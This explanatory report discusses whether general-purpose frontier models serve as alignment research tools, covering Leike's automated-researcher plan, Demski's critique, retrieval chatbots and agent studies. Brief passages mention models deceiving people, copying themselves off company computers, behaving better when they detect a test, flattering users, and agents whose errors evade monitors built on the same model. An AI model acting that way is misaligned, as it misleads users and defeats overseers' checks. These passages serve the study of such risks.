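# General-purpose frontier models as alignment research tools, from GPT-4 to 2026

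## What alignment research involves and what makes a model a tool for it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. One researcher might train a language model to stop flattering its users, while another looks for signs that a model behaves better during tests than outside them. Researchers now do part of this work with language models, including general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and its successors, which were not built for alignment research. Whether such a model counts as an alignment research tool depends on the meaning of "tool", which people use in at least three ways.

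The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim of the field as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It divides the methods into forward alignment, or training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, or gathering evidence on whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly.

Researchers disagree about what alignment with "intentions and values" requires. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others call it misaligned if its outputs create or worsen harmful trends in society. The oldest use of the term concerns highly capable future systems that might pursue undesirable ends and resist human control. These ideals can conflict. For example,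 making a model invent fewer facts improves reliability and may reduce misinformation, but someone mainly worried about an AI takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent.

### From text predictor to agent

A general-purpose frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, trained for a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with systems specialised for one function or domain. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but later models have long since surpassed it.

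Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next word of a document. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. It may answer a question, or it may respond with more questions, since many documents are lists of questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, notes that the base model could respond in ways far from what the user wanted.

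Developers turn the predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples selected for a particular use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the kinds they prefer. Another form of reinforcement learning uses a program to check answers, such as sums or code, and rewards the correct ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

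OpenAI found that GPT-4's abilities came mainly from pre-training and that RLHF did not improve its exam scores, while post-training steered its behaviour. Since January 2025, however, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

RLHF is an alignment technique, so a chat assistant is in one sense a product of alignment research, but that doesn't mean that anyone built it for alignment research. OpenAI trained these models to follow the intentions of users in general, and a researcher studying deception gets the same assistant as any other user.

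A chat assistant replies and then waits. If it writes code, the user has to run the code and paste back any error message. An agent runs the code and reads the error message itself. Developers build an agent by putting a model inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to continue from one step to the next. The model may be the same one the chat assistant uses. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. In a programming task these would be reading the error message, deciding what to change, keeping track of earlier attempts and running the code again.

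### Three types of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt for the research organisation Forethought, divides alignment research into three types according to what it would take to automate each. This division is finer than the two "buckets" of tasks that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AXRP podcast. A hypothetical study of deception could include a task of each type.

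*Empirical alignment research* means designing and running experiments. For example, a researcher might use two copies of a small language model as sales assistants in a simulated shop. She would train one copy with a reward for every sale and the other with a reward for polite replies, then count how often each says something false about the goods.

*Conceptual alignment research* uses theory or judgement to work out what alignment requires, how to achieve it and how to measure it. One such task is defining what counts as a lie. A model that repeats a false claim from its training data may not be deceiving anyone, but one that gives an inspector the right answer and a customer the wrong one probably is. Researchers have to choose between possible definitions and work out which observations would tell the two cases apart.

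*Direct alignment work* makes a particular system more aligned. Before a company trains its next model, for example, an employee might review the training tasks and remove those that reward false answers. Cotton-Barratt includes such audits in this category, along with monitoring systems during training and replacing human feedback with AI feedback. He calls empirical work science and direct work engineering. General models did some of this engineering early on. During GPT-4's RLHF training, OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier, given instructions but no worked examples, to judge responses to safety-related prompts and supply part of the reward.

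Cotton-Barratt groups the design of benchmarks, the standard tests that give a model a score, with conceptual research. This is the least obvious choice in his scheme, because in practice the people who run experiments often design the measures too, and he grants that this is often the hardest part of empirical work. His reason is that an agent looking for a training method to raise a score gets a clear signal after every attempt, while an agent trying to invent a measure of honesty does not, because whether the measure captures honesty is the open question. He finds it easy to imagine agents automating the rest of empirical research while people still design the measures. If that happened, experiments would become easy to run and good measures would be more valuable than before.

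A recent experiment falls clearly on one side of his line. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods against ten failures, including deception. They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them, such as MASK for deception. They distinguish this task from problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Success on their task is therefore evidence about empirical work, but it doesn't show whether the agents could have devised a benchmark like MASK.

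Other writers make a similar distinction. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical from conceptual research, and he suspects that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than work in other sciences. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the field contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise.

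Cotton-Barratt argues for this sorting but offers no measurements to support it. He also says the types blur. For example, the researcher with the shop may discover halfway through her experiment that her count of lies includes jokes, and she then has to solve a conceptual problem before she can continue. The types therefore fit single tasks better than projects or people.

### Three tests for calling a model a research tool

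People who call a model a tool for alignment research tend to apply one of three tests without saying which. The field has no agreed standard, and the division into three is this report's own, made to keep different claims separate.

Under the **use** test, a model is a tool if researchers use it in their work. This is a low standard, which a spreadsheet also meets. Surveys and usage logs can settle whether a model meets it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 55% used Claude for debugging every day (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). That figure covers staff from across the company, not alignment researchers specifically. Anthropic's alignment and safety staff used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to visualize their data. OpenAI made a similar claim when it launched GPT-4, saying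 it was using the model to help people evaluate AI outputs.

A model provides **uplift** if it makes the work better or faster than it would have been without the model. Showing this requires a comparison, and people's own impressions are a poor substitute. Respondents to the Anthropic survey put their productivity gain at 50% on average, but the company also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI had helped them. Some Anthropic staff reported spending considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its code. OpenAI claimed uplift when it stated on its product page that GPT-4 had "expedited our safety work", but it gave no comparison.

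A further difficulty is that models change which work gets done. Employees in the Anthropic survey estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. These tasks have no earlier completion time for comparison, so they have to be judged by whether they were worth doing.

A model passes the **specificity** test if somebody designed or adapted it for alignment research, or if it has a differential benefit, meaning that it helps alignment research more than it helps research on making AI more capable. The degree of design or adaptation varies. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a clearly purpose-built model, trained to plan alignment experiments. It receives a short research proposal and has to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, including data sources and measures. Its critic during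 training is Claude Opus 4.5, a general model adapted only lightly, with a page of instructions to act as an expert in the field.

*Differential benefit* is harder to establish, and design does not guarantee it. A model that plans good experiments on honesty may be equally good at planning experiments to raise mathematics scores. Cotton-Barratt thinks the abilities needed to automate empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, so he sees little point in trying to speed up empirical alignment research in particular. Whether a model passes this test also depends on which ideal of alignment one holds. If alignment means reliable performance of tasks, as in the first ideal that Jha and colleagues describe, then almost anything that makes models more competent is also progress in alignment, and the test's distinction between alignment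 and capabilities nearly disappears. That distinction matters most to people who fear a takeover, because they think added competence can be part of the danger.

### A worked example: debugging a deception experiment

Suppose the researcher with the simulated shop has a script that should train each copy only on the sales assistant's lines. A wrong index makes it train on the customers' lines too, and one copy has begun asking for refunds. She pastes the script and some of the odd replies into an ordinary chat assistant. The assistant points out the wrong index, she corrects it, and the next run looks right.

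The model passes the test of use. The task belongs to empirical alignment research, and she did it with the model.

This episode doesn't show whether there was uplift. Without the assistant, she might have found the fault in ten minutes by printing out what the script was feeding to the model, or she might have lost two days to it. A trial could measure uplift by giving similar faults to a number of researchers, randomly choosing who may use the assistant, and timing how long each takes to get the script working, including time spent checking. It would also have to check that the experiments were still valid. For example, an assistant might suggest dropping every conversation that triggers the problem. If that removed more conversations from one copy's training than from the other's, the script would run but the comparison between the two copies would be spoiled. Even a real gain may be small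 across a whole project. If debugging takes a tenth of the hours, halving it saves a twentieth.

The model fails the specificity criterion because nobody adapted it for alignment research. The same faulty index would break a script that trains a model to do arithmetic, and the assistant would find it just as quickly. This is no reason for her to stop using the assistant, but it helps every machine-learning project with a similar script equally.

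The test of specificity could have a different result if she asked the same assistant a different question. She might ask whether her test conversations make it obvious to the copies that they are being tested, which could lead them to behave better than usual. Good advice on that would be very useful for a study of deception but less useful to someone training a model for arithmetic. The test therefore has to be applied to a model and a task together.

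Debugging in a chat window is also becoming less typical. In a study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly had the agent run code and analyse data from start to finish. An agent running the shop experiment could write the script, then find and correct the wrong index before the researcher knew about it. There would be no debugging session to time, so a test of uplift would have to compare whole experiments.

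## The arguments for a general assistant and for a purpose-built tool

Nearly seven months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI published a plan to have AI systems do alignment research. The plan described a system narrower than a general assistant. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, had set out the idea earlier in 2022 as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth using. He thought people might not be able to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but could build a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research, then use it to help align a more capable successor.

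OpenAI's August 2022 plan listed training AI systems to do alignment research third, after training models on human feedback and training them to help people evaluate outputs. Researchers would hand over more and more of the work and spend their own time reviewing it, which assumes that reviewing alignment research is much easier than producing it. The system would need only human-level ability in the relevant domains. OpenAI expected such "narrower" systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones or ones much smarter than people. Leike added that the system could work without access to the open internet, and that its answers could leave out things it had learned, as long as some of those answers were useful.

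The company named three of its systems as possible foundations for research assistants: InstructGPT, WebGPT (which could browse the web) and Codex (which wrote code). It judged that none of them was capable enough yet.

OpenAI also admitted that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first, in which case it would arrive too late to help. A narrow tool avoids this problem only if the skills needed for alignment research can be separated from the dangerous ones. Leike later proposed that developers could check this by testing how well a model deceives people or copies itself out of the company's computers, and comparing the results with how much it helps in research.

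### Why a general model might be enough

Much of OpenAI's case for narrow research systems also supports general ones. Many alignment tasks take the form of language or code, and pre-training leaves a language model "preloaded" with knowledge, including about human values. Breadth is useful because research problems cross subjects. In one afternoon, the researcher with the simulated shop might need a training script, a statistical test and a summary of what philosophers count as lying. The developer of a narrow tool for her would have to anticipate each of those requests.

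The alignment field also gets general progress without paying for it. Leike told AXRP in July 2023 that he was not working on making models smart enough for alignment research, because many other people were and he was sure they would succeed. A researcher who waits for the next general release pays only to use it. OpenAI had promised in 2022 to give outside alignment researchers access to a useful model once it had one. A general release provides that access incidentally, but it also provides it to everyone who works on capabilities.

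Leike divided the work of alignment researchers into machine-learning engineering and everything else. Engineering means implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, and he expected AI systems to become very good at this regardless of what alignment researchers did. The rest is mostly deciding what to study, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike thought this was a large part of the work because experts still disagreed about which directions were promising. He argued that alignment would gain more from AI than other research only if people deliberately worked to automate these decisions.

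He cared about the remainder because it limits how much automation can multiply research output. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks, which he said would multiply output by up to 1,000. If automated work takes no time and people still have to do a share *s* of the original hours, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. For example, if deciding what to study takes a tenth of the hours, perfect automation of all the engineering multiplies output by at most ten. To reach 1,000, people's share has to fall to a thousandth.

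Leike also gave a reason for a purpose-built tool, based more on trust than usefulness, that applies even if a general assistant would do better research. A chatbot that is better aligned but less capable than its rivals will struggle to sell. An automated alignment researcher doesn't have to sell, since the alternative is hiring more people, so its developer can accept worse performance in exchange for more control. For example, the developer could train it on small, self-contained tasks and have people judge each step, whereas a company focused on performance might reward only the final result.

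### Demski's complaint about general assistants

By 2024 some researchers had tried general assistants and been disappointed. Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, found them useful for programming but nearly useless for his own field, the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety. He could get a model to fix bad code by pointing out problems until the code worked, but when he tried to discuss safety research, he wrote, "I just get garbage." He had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and he found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for this purpose.

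Demski thought the contrast between coding and mathematical philosophy needed explaining, because the tasks look similar. Both turn an informal description into a formal one, written in code or as axioms. Colleagues suggested that the models had been trained on far less mathematical philosophy than code, or that philosophy is harder, and he thought both might be part of the answer. Another difference is that code either runs or fails, so a programmer knows at once whether a correction has worked, while a bad set of axioms can look fine for weeks.

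Demski's evidence is one person's impression, and he said so. He also noted in a footnote that language models help beginners more than experts, so his impression might only show that he was a worse programmer than safety researcher. A fair comparison would need people equally skilled in both subjects, or a programmer as expert in programming as Demski is in philosophy.

Part of Demski's complaint was that the assistants agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, when he wanted new ideas or criticism. When they attempted structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. He attributed some of this to developers and customers preferring autonomy. Companies train a model to take a request and deliver an answer, and he compared the result to a nervous intern in their first week. His brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking of making a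 role-playing game, and pressed enter before explaining what kind. The chatbot replied with a list of generic advice, though a question would have been more useful.

Demski thought developers favour autonomy for reasons that have little to do with what experts need. A company can train an image generator on finished pictures, but a tool that helps an artist revise a picture needs revision data, which is harder to collect. A button that produces the finished product is also easier to imagine than a good working partnership, and easier to sell to whoever controls the budget.

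This led him to object to OpenAI's goal of an automated alignment researcher. He wanted people to stay closely involved, and he saw something circular in the project. If someone's main approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research, it is unclear what research the AI is speeding up. He proposed that engineers build tools for safety researchers who had their own research programmes. The researchers would test the tools on real problems and report what went wrong. Such a partnership could be between two people or two organisations.

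He also described how a researcher might give feedback. She would highlight a faulty passage in a model's reply and choose or write a correction. The system would then suggest a change to the model's written principles and show examples of how it would affect other conversations. She could revise the change until it did what she wanted. The developer would learn much more from this than from the usual thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

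The previews matter because training can have odd side effects. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, in which the model learns from a written set of principles. Demski noticed that whenever he discussed alignment with Claude, it brought up Constitutional AI as the solution, often incoherently. He believed Anthropic had only wanted the model to know basic facts about itself. A commenter replied that the enthusiasm was a natural result of the method, and Demski answered that it was still unintended. Either way, training a model to help with one kind of alignment research could also teach it to promote that kind.

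Cost was a further obstacle. Demski estimated that individuals and small groups could afford to fine-tune models with around 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but not models above 40 billion, where he had seen new training carry over well to other conversations. Tools built around existing models can also fall behind newer models. A retrieval chatbot for AI safety was still running on GPT-3.5 when its makers discussed it in the comments on his essay, about a year after GPT-4 came out.

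### What chat training may take away

While Demski wanted more training of the right kind, another group of alignment researchers thought that developers had already trained the models too much. In 2023 they proposed cyborgism, in which a person works directly with a base model and supplies all the direction. A base model continues a text in whatever manner the text so far suggests, so a skilled user can draw many different styles and lines of thought from it. They argued that RLHF makes the model behave more as if it had goals and narrows this range, so a researcher who uses a chat assistant gets only what its trained preferences allow.

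Developers have good commercial reasons for that training, since they need a product that stays on topic and doesn't produce offensive text in public. A researcher working alone can throw away a bad answer, so she may not want to give up any variety to avoid one.

Loom, the standard example of a tool for this approach, is an interface that shows several continuations of one text as branches of a tree. The user keeps the promising branches, prunes the others and can start again from any point. The researcher with the shop might begin a list of ways to mislead a customer without saying anything false, generate 20 continuations, and keep the two she had not thought of.

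Cyborgism fits partly on each side of the argument. It uses a general model that is less adapted than a chat assistant, inside an interface built for a particular way of thinking. It also depends on a developer giving researchers access to the base model.

There was little evidence that it worked. Most of the evidence came from one heavy user of GPT-3, who said the model had helped mainly by teaching them how such models behave and was still too weak to help much with alignment research directly. When a commenter suggested to Demski that a base model might continue an alignment paper well, the reply was that a similar attempt had produced nothing interesting. The proposers worried most that their tools would also help capabilities researchers. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and, if necessary, keeping the tools private.

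### Replies to Demski

The simplest reply to Demski was that he was using the models badly. When a commenter asked to see his prompts, he said they were mostly many pages of conversation in which he rambled about a topic and skimmed the model's replies because they were bad. The commenter had never succeeded with long conversations either, but got good results on loosely defined technical questions by asking one at a time, rephrasing it and generating several answers. If that also works for safety theory, researchers can adapt a general model with a page of instructions or better prompting habits, without training a special one. Demski agreed that he should write down a concrete task that Claude could not do so that others could try it, which would be better evidence than either person's impressions.

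Another commenter pointed out that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on fairly ordinary machine learning or mathematics. This does not contradict Demski, whose complaint was about work specific to alignment. But it does mean that an assistant that helps only with code is still a good tool for a researcher who spends four days a week on code and one on theory.

A harder objection for Demski was that everybody would like a better collaborator, since people who plan data centres or research reinforcement learning also have complex problems to talk through. His answer depended on the part of his proposal. He thought training a model on feedback from safety researchers would mainly improve its help with safety research, and that the project could keep checking this. He conceded that the tools for giving feedback would work in any field. Connecting language models to software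 that checks proofs worried him more, because it would be a general advance.

He may have been too confident about the feedback. He valued fine-tuning large models because what they learn in one conversation carries over to many others. But a model that learns from safety researchers to ask clarifying questions and criticise weak arguments will probably do the same for someone designing a faster training method. Narrow lessons, such as the details of a particular theory, are the most likely to stay within alignment, but they help fewer people.

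### Does equal help favour alignment?

Leike thought AI that helped everybody might still be good for alignment. He told AXRP that if AI systems automate many research tasks and the alignment and capabilities communities benefit equally, alignment benefits "a lot more because it's a smaller community". But one of Demski's commenters worried that a tool that multiplied everyone's efforts equally would do harm overall, because people put more effort into capabilities, and Demski shared the worry.

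Both arguments leave something out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 10,000 on capabilities. The table measures their output in units of what one unaided researcher produces.

| Invented case | Alignment | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 10,000 | 1 : 100 |
| Both outputs double | 200 | 20,000 | 1 : 100 |
| Each field gains 1,000 automated researchers | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1 : 10 |
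| 10,000 automated researchers, a fifth of them for alignment | 2,100 | 18,000 | about 1 : 9 |
| Engineering becomes free, having taken 50% of alignment hours and 80% of capabilities hours | 200 | 50,000 | 1 : 250 |

If "equally" means that both outputs double, the ratio between them stays the same whatever the size of the alignment community. In absolute terms, though, capabilities research gains 100 times as much as alignment research.

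Leike's claim does hold if "equally" means that each field gets the same number of automated researchers. He may have meant this, since he described AI as a kind of recruit that a team can add by buying more chips. But then whether a general model favours alignment depends more on who gets the chips than on the model. OpenAI had just promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its new "superalignment" team, which Leike co-led. A fifth of the automated researchers would be a far larger share than alignment's 1% of the people in the example. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, recounts that the team later collapsed, so the promise did not secure that share for long.

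Diminishing returns could also support the claim, but only if the percentage gain in progress from doubling output shrinks as a field grows. If progress in both fields grows with the square root of output, doubling output raises progress by 41% in each, regardless of size. If progress instead levels off as a field grows, following *n*/(*n* + 1,000), where *n* is the field's output, then doubling alignment's output from 100 to 200 raises its progress by 83%, while doubling capabilities' output from 10,000 to 20,000 raises its progress by only 5%. Leike needs to assume that capabilities research has used up most of its easy gains and alignment research has not.

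Leike came close to saying this in the interview. He said it was an open question how many easy improvements in training efficiency remained. He also noted that large pre-training runs take months, which would give alignment researchers time to use a new model before capabilities researchers could use it to produce a successor. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from computation during use, so that delay now offers less protection. Leike's later writing doesn't fit well with a levelling-off either. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he warned that capabilities might improve much more rapidly as AI automates more of the research, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

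From the start, critics of OpenAI's plan doubted that anyone could build an assistant that was useful for alignment research but useless for AI research in general. They also expected companies in a race to use any such assistant mainly for capabilities. Some added that parts of alignment research may be hard to speed up, which is a serious problem even if AI helps both fields equally. Suppose alignment needs seven years of research and then a two-year trial that nobody can shorten, while dangerous systems are ten years of research away. Alignment would then finish a year before dangerous systems arrive. If AI doubles the speed of all research, alignment takes five and a half years, but dangerous systems arrive in five.

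Leike conceded in 2022 that a system close in design to his minimal viable product might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He argued that machine-learning research would be automated anyway, so building an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace. One critic found this reply strange, since something can be inevitable and still be unsafe. They were partly answering different questions. If Leike was right, alignment researchers do little harm by using or adapting general models. But the models' arrival could still be bad for alignment, and that was the critics' main worry.

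The last row of the table shows how engineering help alone could favour capabilities. If capabilities researchers spend more of their time on engineering, they gain more when it no longer takes any time. Leike's division of tasks gives a better argument than the size of the community does. Alignment researchers probably spend more of their time deciding what to study, so a tool for that could help them more. But if engineering stops taking time first, as he expected, researchers in both fields will spend nearly all their time deciding what to study. A tool that improves everyone's decisions equally would then leave the ratio unchanged again. To change it, the tool would have to be better at alignment questions in particular, which is what Demski was asking for.

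### The argument after the agents of 2025 and 2026

Leike's prediction about engineering has held up well. He now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he reported that Claude Code was writing almost all of the research code there. At the start of 2025, people had written most of it by hand. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A manager willing to make that trade must believe the tools make each remaining person at least about 11% to 33% more productive. The managers' employer sells the tools, and nobody had to give up any staff. Even so, the poll suggests that general models had become valuable to alignment teams.

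The agents that Chen and colleagues used to work on ten alignment failures also ran on a general model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results. Someone who wants a purpose-built tool can point out that people designed nearly everything around the model, including the benchmarks and the limits on training time, but the work did not require a model specialised in alignment.

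Researchers now disagree mostly about how much the need for human judgement will limit automation. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing between directions. Africa expects AI to help with brainstorming but not to replace human judgement within 18 months of March 2026. Leike also thinks that research taste may remain a bottleneck, but he plays it down because such decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

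These two views are more compatible than they seem. Suppose an experiment takes 20 hours, one of them spent deciding what to test. Judgement is then 5% of the work, as Leike might say. If agents take over the other 19 hours, the researcher can run 20 experiments in the time she used to spend on one, but she spends all of that time deciding what to test. Judgement has become the bottleneck, as Africa says, because agents do the rest. The two differ about the remedy. Africa would stop funding extra capacity for implementation, since he expects the value of senior researchers with good taste to rise sharply. Leike would train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many things and filter the results. The second approach depends on good filtering, and he admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear answers.

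Chen's result with the human ideas is only weak evidence against Africa, since the agents' problems already had benchmarks.

Cotton-Barratt makes the clearest current case for deliberate effort. He would leave the automation of empirical work to general progress, but thinks it is probably good to push the automation of conceptual research. He grants that this carries some danger, because the same abilities could contribute to dangerous technologies. His suggestions include selecting training data, building scaffolds that draw more research out of existing models, and creating benchmarks for conceptual work. These all adapt general models, which is a modest step compared with building a separate model for alignment.

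Researchers still disagree about the order of work. Carlsmith would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, do a great deal of it with AI, and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. The founders of Sequent, a new nonprofit, expect theory to help earlier. In their launch announcement, *Sequent*, they argue that a more principled approach gives better filters for deciding which directions to pursue, and so allows more automation. On Carlsmith's view, a team can get a long way with general agents before it has good tools for theory, but if Sequent's founders are right, that team may soon be producing results faster than it can tell which ones matter.

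Demski's objection to autonomy has become more pressing. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI took some comfort in language models not being independent agents out of the box, but developers have since worked hard to turn them into agents. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors may go unnoticed when agents are given tasks that people cannot supervise well. A commenter on Leike's essay added that human scientists catch mistakes partly because different groups make different ones, and that a field relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, could lose this protection. The commenter also thought the errors would be hard to isolate, since an agent makes small judgements throughout its work, down to which results to plot. A specialised tool doesn't solve this problem if it runs on the same general model as the agent it checks. For example, if the researcher with the shop has one agent run her experiment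 and a purpose-built critic check it, and both run on Claude, they may overlook the same mistake.

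## Reading, planning and writing

Before the researcher with the simulated shop can run her experiment, she has to find out what others have tried, choose a question and write a plan that colleagues can criticise. Alignment researchers had views on which of these jobs a model should take over before GPT-4 was released. In December 2022, the forum post *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) reported 22 responses to a survey meant to help decide which tools to build.

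The respondents who did conceptual work mostly read, took notes, thought and talked to colleagues. Those who programmed or did interpretability research spent by far the most time coding and debugging. One estimated that this took 70 to 75% of their time on interpretability studies. Help with reading and planning would therefore matter most to the conceptual researchers.

They complained that there were too many papers, that writing was slow and that new ideas were hard to generate. One wanted to know whether an idea already existed under a different name. Another said the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing.

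The organisers also described imaginary tools and asked people to assume they worked. Many respondents strongly agreed that an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers, giving feedback on their drafts, would make them more productive. They were less keen on a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts written by GPT. Several worried that easily generated writing would fill the real forum with half-formed thoughts and make good ideas from newcomers harder to find. One respondent liked the idea of a tool for expanding outlines and wanted it to show whether an argument worked, but feared it would just defend the argument as convincingly as possible.

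The survey asked 22 volunteers about tools that did not exist, so it could only record what they wanted. One of the more sceptical respondents anticipated the specificity test. They thought alignment might depend less on absorbing a large literature than on understanding a few people's half-formed ideas, and that literature tools might mainly speed up other research.

### GPT-4's summaries on LessWrong

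Summarising is the simplest of these jobs to hand over to a model. But to check the summary, the researcher has to read the article, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

In 2023 an account called gpt4_summaries posted GPT-4's summaries as comments under articles on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. LessWrong comments have two kinds of vote, and the account asked readers to use one for whether the summary was useful or harmful and the other for whether it was correct. A typical comment gave the gist and the main arguments, then listed strengths, weaknesses, links to other ideas in AI safety, factual mistakes and missing arguments.

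The replies in *All of gpt4_summaries's Comments + Replies* were mixed. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the summary of his article on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on a board game, "surprisingly decent", and said the weaknesses were things he had not tried to cover. A reader of a long article on many topics found its summary neither useful nor accurate. The article was too long for GPT-4 to take in at once, so the account had summarised it in pieces and then summarised the summaries. Later models accept much longer texts, so this workaround is less necessary.

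Other faults were unrelated to length. GPT-4 correctly labelled one essay as satire, then listed its satirical tone and lack of scientific backing as weaknesses. For an article about working out an agent's hidden goals, it wrote that the content might interact with value alignment, robustness, transparency and interpretability, which is true of almost any post on the forum. Under "factual mistakes" it nearly always reported none, and it switched between checking the article and checking its own summary. Having GPT-4 check its own summary gives little protection, because a model that has misread a passage can misread it again.

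The experiment shows that GPT-4 could write a fair summary of a focused article. It did not compare these summaries with anything else, such as the author's abstract, or measure whether anyone saved time, so it provides little evidence about uplift.

### What retrieval adds to a general model

If a researcher asks an assistant with no search tool for papers on dishonest sales agents, the model writes what such a reference would probably look like, and may attach a real author's name to a title that nobody wrote. She discovers the error when she looks for the paper. She takes longer to notice when a paper exists but doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

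Retrieval reduces the first kind of error by giving the model documents to work from. *AI Safety Chatbot*, an announcement by the team behind the website AISafety.info, explains how its makers did this with an ordinary OpenAI model:

1. A program collects papers, books and blog posts about alignment, and stores them with details of where they came from. Forum posts need a minimum score from readers to get in.
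2. It cuts the text into chunks of a fixed size.
3. It turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these in a database.
4. When a user asks a question, the program looks for the chunks closest to it in meaning. A common measure of closeness for two vectors **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
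5. The program puts those chunks into the prompt, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
6. The model writes an answer with links to the articles that the chunks came from.

None of this changes the model, so the makers can replace it with a newer one. They also offer answers at three levels of difficulty from the same chunks by changing the instructions. Most of the adaptation is in the collection of texts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes an early version of the collection, with about 54 million words, which the chatbot's makers later revised to favour quality over quantity.

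Retrieval helps with two of the complaints in the 2022 survey. It gives the model access to a specialised literature that may have made up very little of its training data. And because the search compares meanings, it can find an earlier version of an idea even if it was worded differently.

The chatbot's makers warn that it may be inaccurate even when it cites references. One reason is that the program may retrieve a passage without its context. Suppose an article spends a paragraph explaining why rewarding sales might teach a model to lie, then argues that it does not. If the program retrieves only that paragraph, the answer will cite the article for a view the article rejects. A researcher can catch this error by following the link to the article.

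The collection can also go out of date. The makers planned automatic updates, but a user later pointed out that the dataset had not been updated and that the chatbot didn't seem to cover some AI safety websites. Somebody must also decide what to include. In replies to readers of *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, which announced the chatbot's predecessor, AlignmentSearch's developers agreed that they should curate the collection or favour some types of content, and said they were investigating how best to do so. A minimum score excludes much poor writing, but also good posts that few people noticed.

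### Proposing research ideas

When the researcher asks for an idea, she supplies a topic, some background and her constraints, and the model returns a proposal. Errors are harder to see here because there is no source to check the proposal against. Generic plans are a common failure. A model might suggest testing several language models on several datasets and having experts rate the honesty of the replies, which is sensible but could apply to hundreds of projects. The researcher can see how little such a plan contains by asking which result would count against her hypothesis.

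In *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) gave four models research papers from five fields and asked them for future research ideas. GPT-4 and Claude 2 produced ideas closer to the perspective of the papers' authors than GPT-3.5 and Gemini did, and Claude 2's ideas were the most varied. But similarity to the authors' perspective is a limited measure of an idea's value, since a model could score well by proposing work the authors had already planned.

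Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a more demanding comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. All the ideas were about prompting, meaning new ways of instructing a language model. Safety was one of seven topics and accounted for five of the 49 human ideas.

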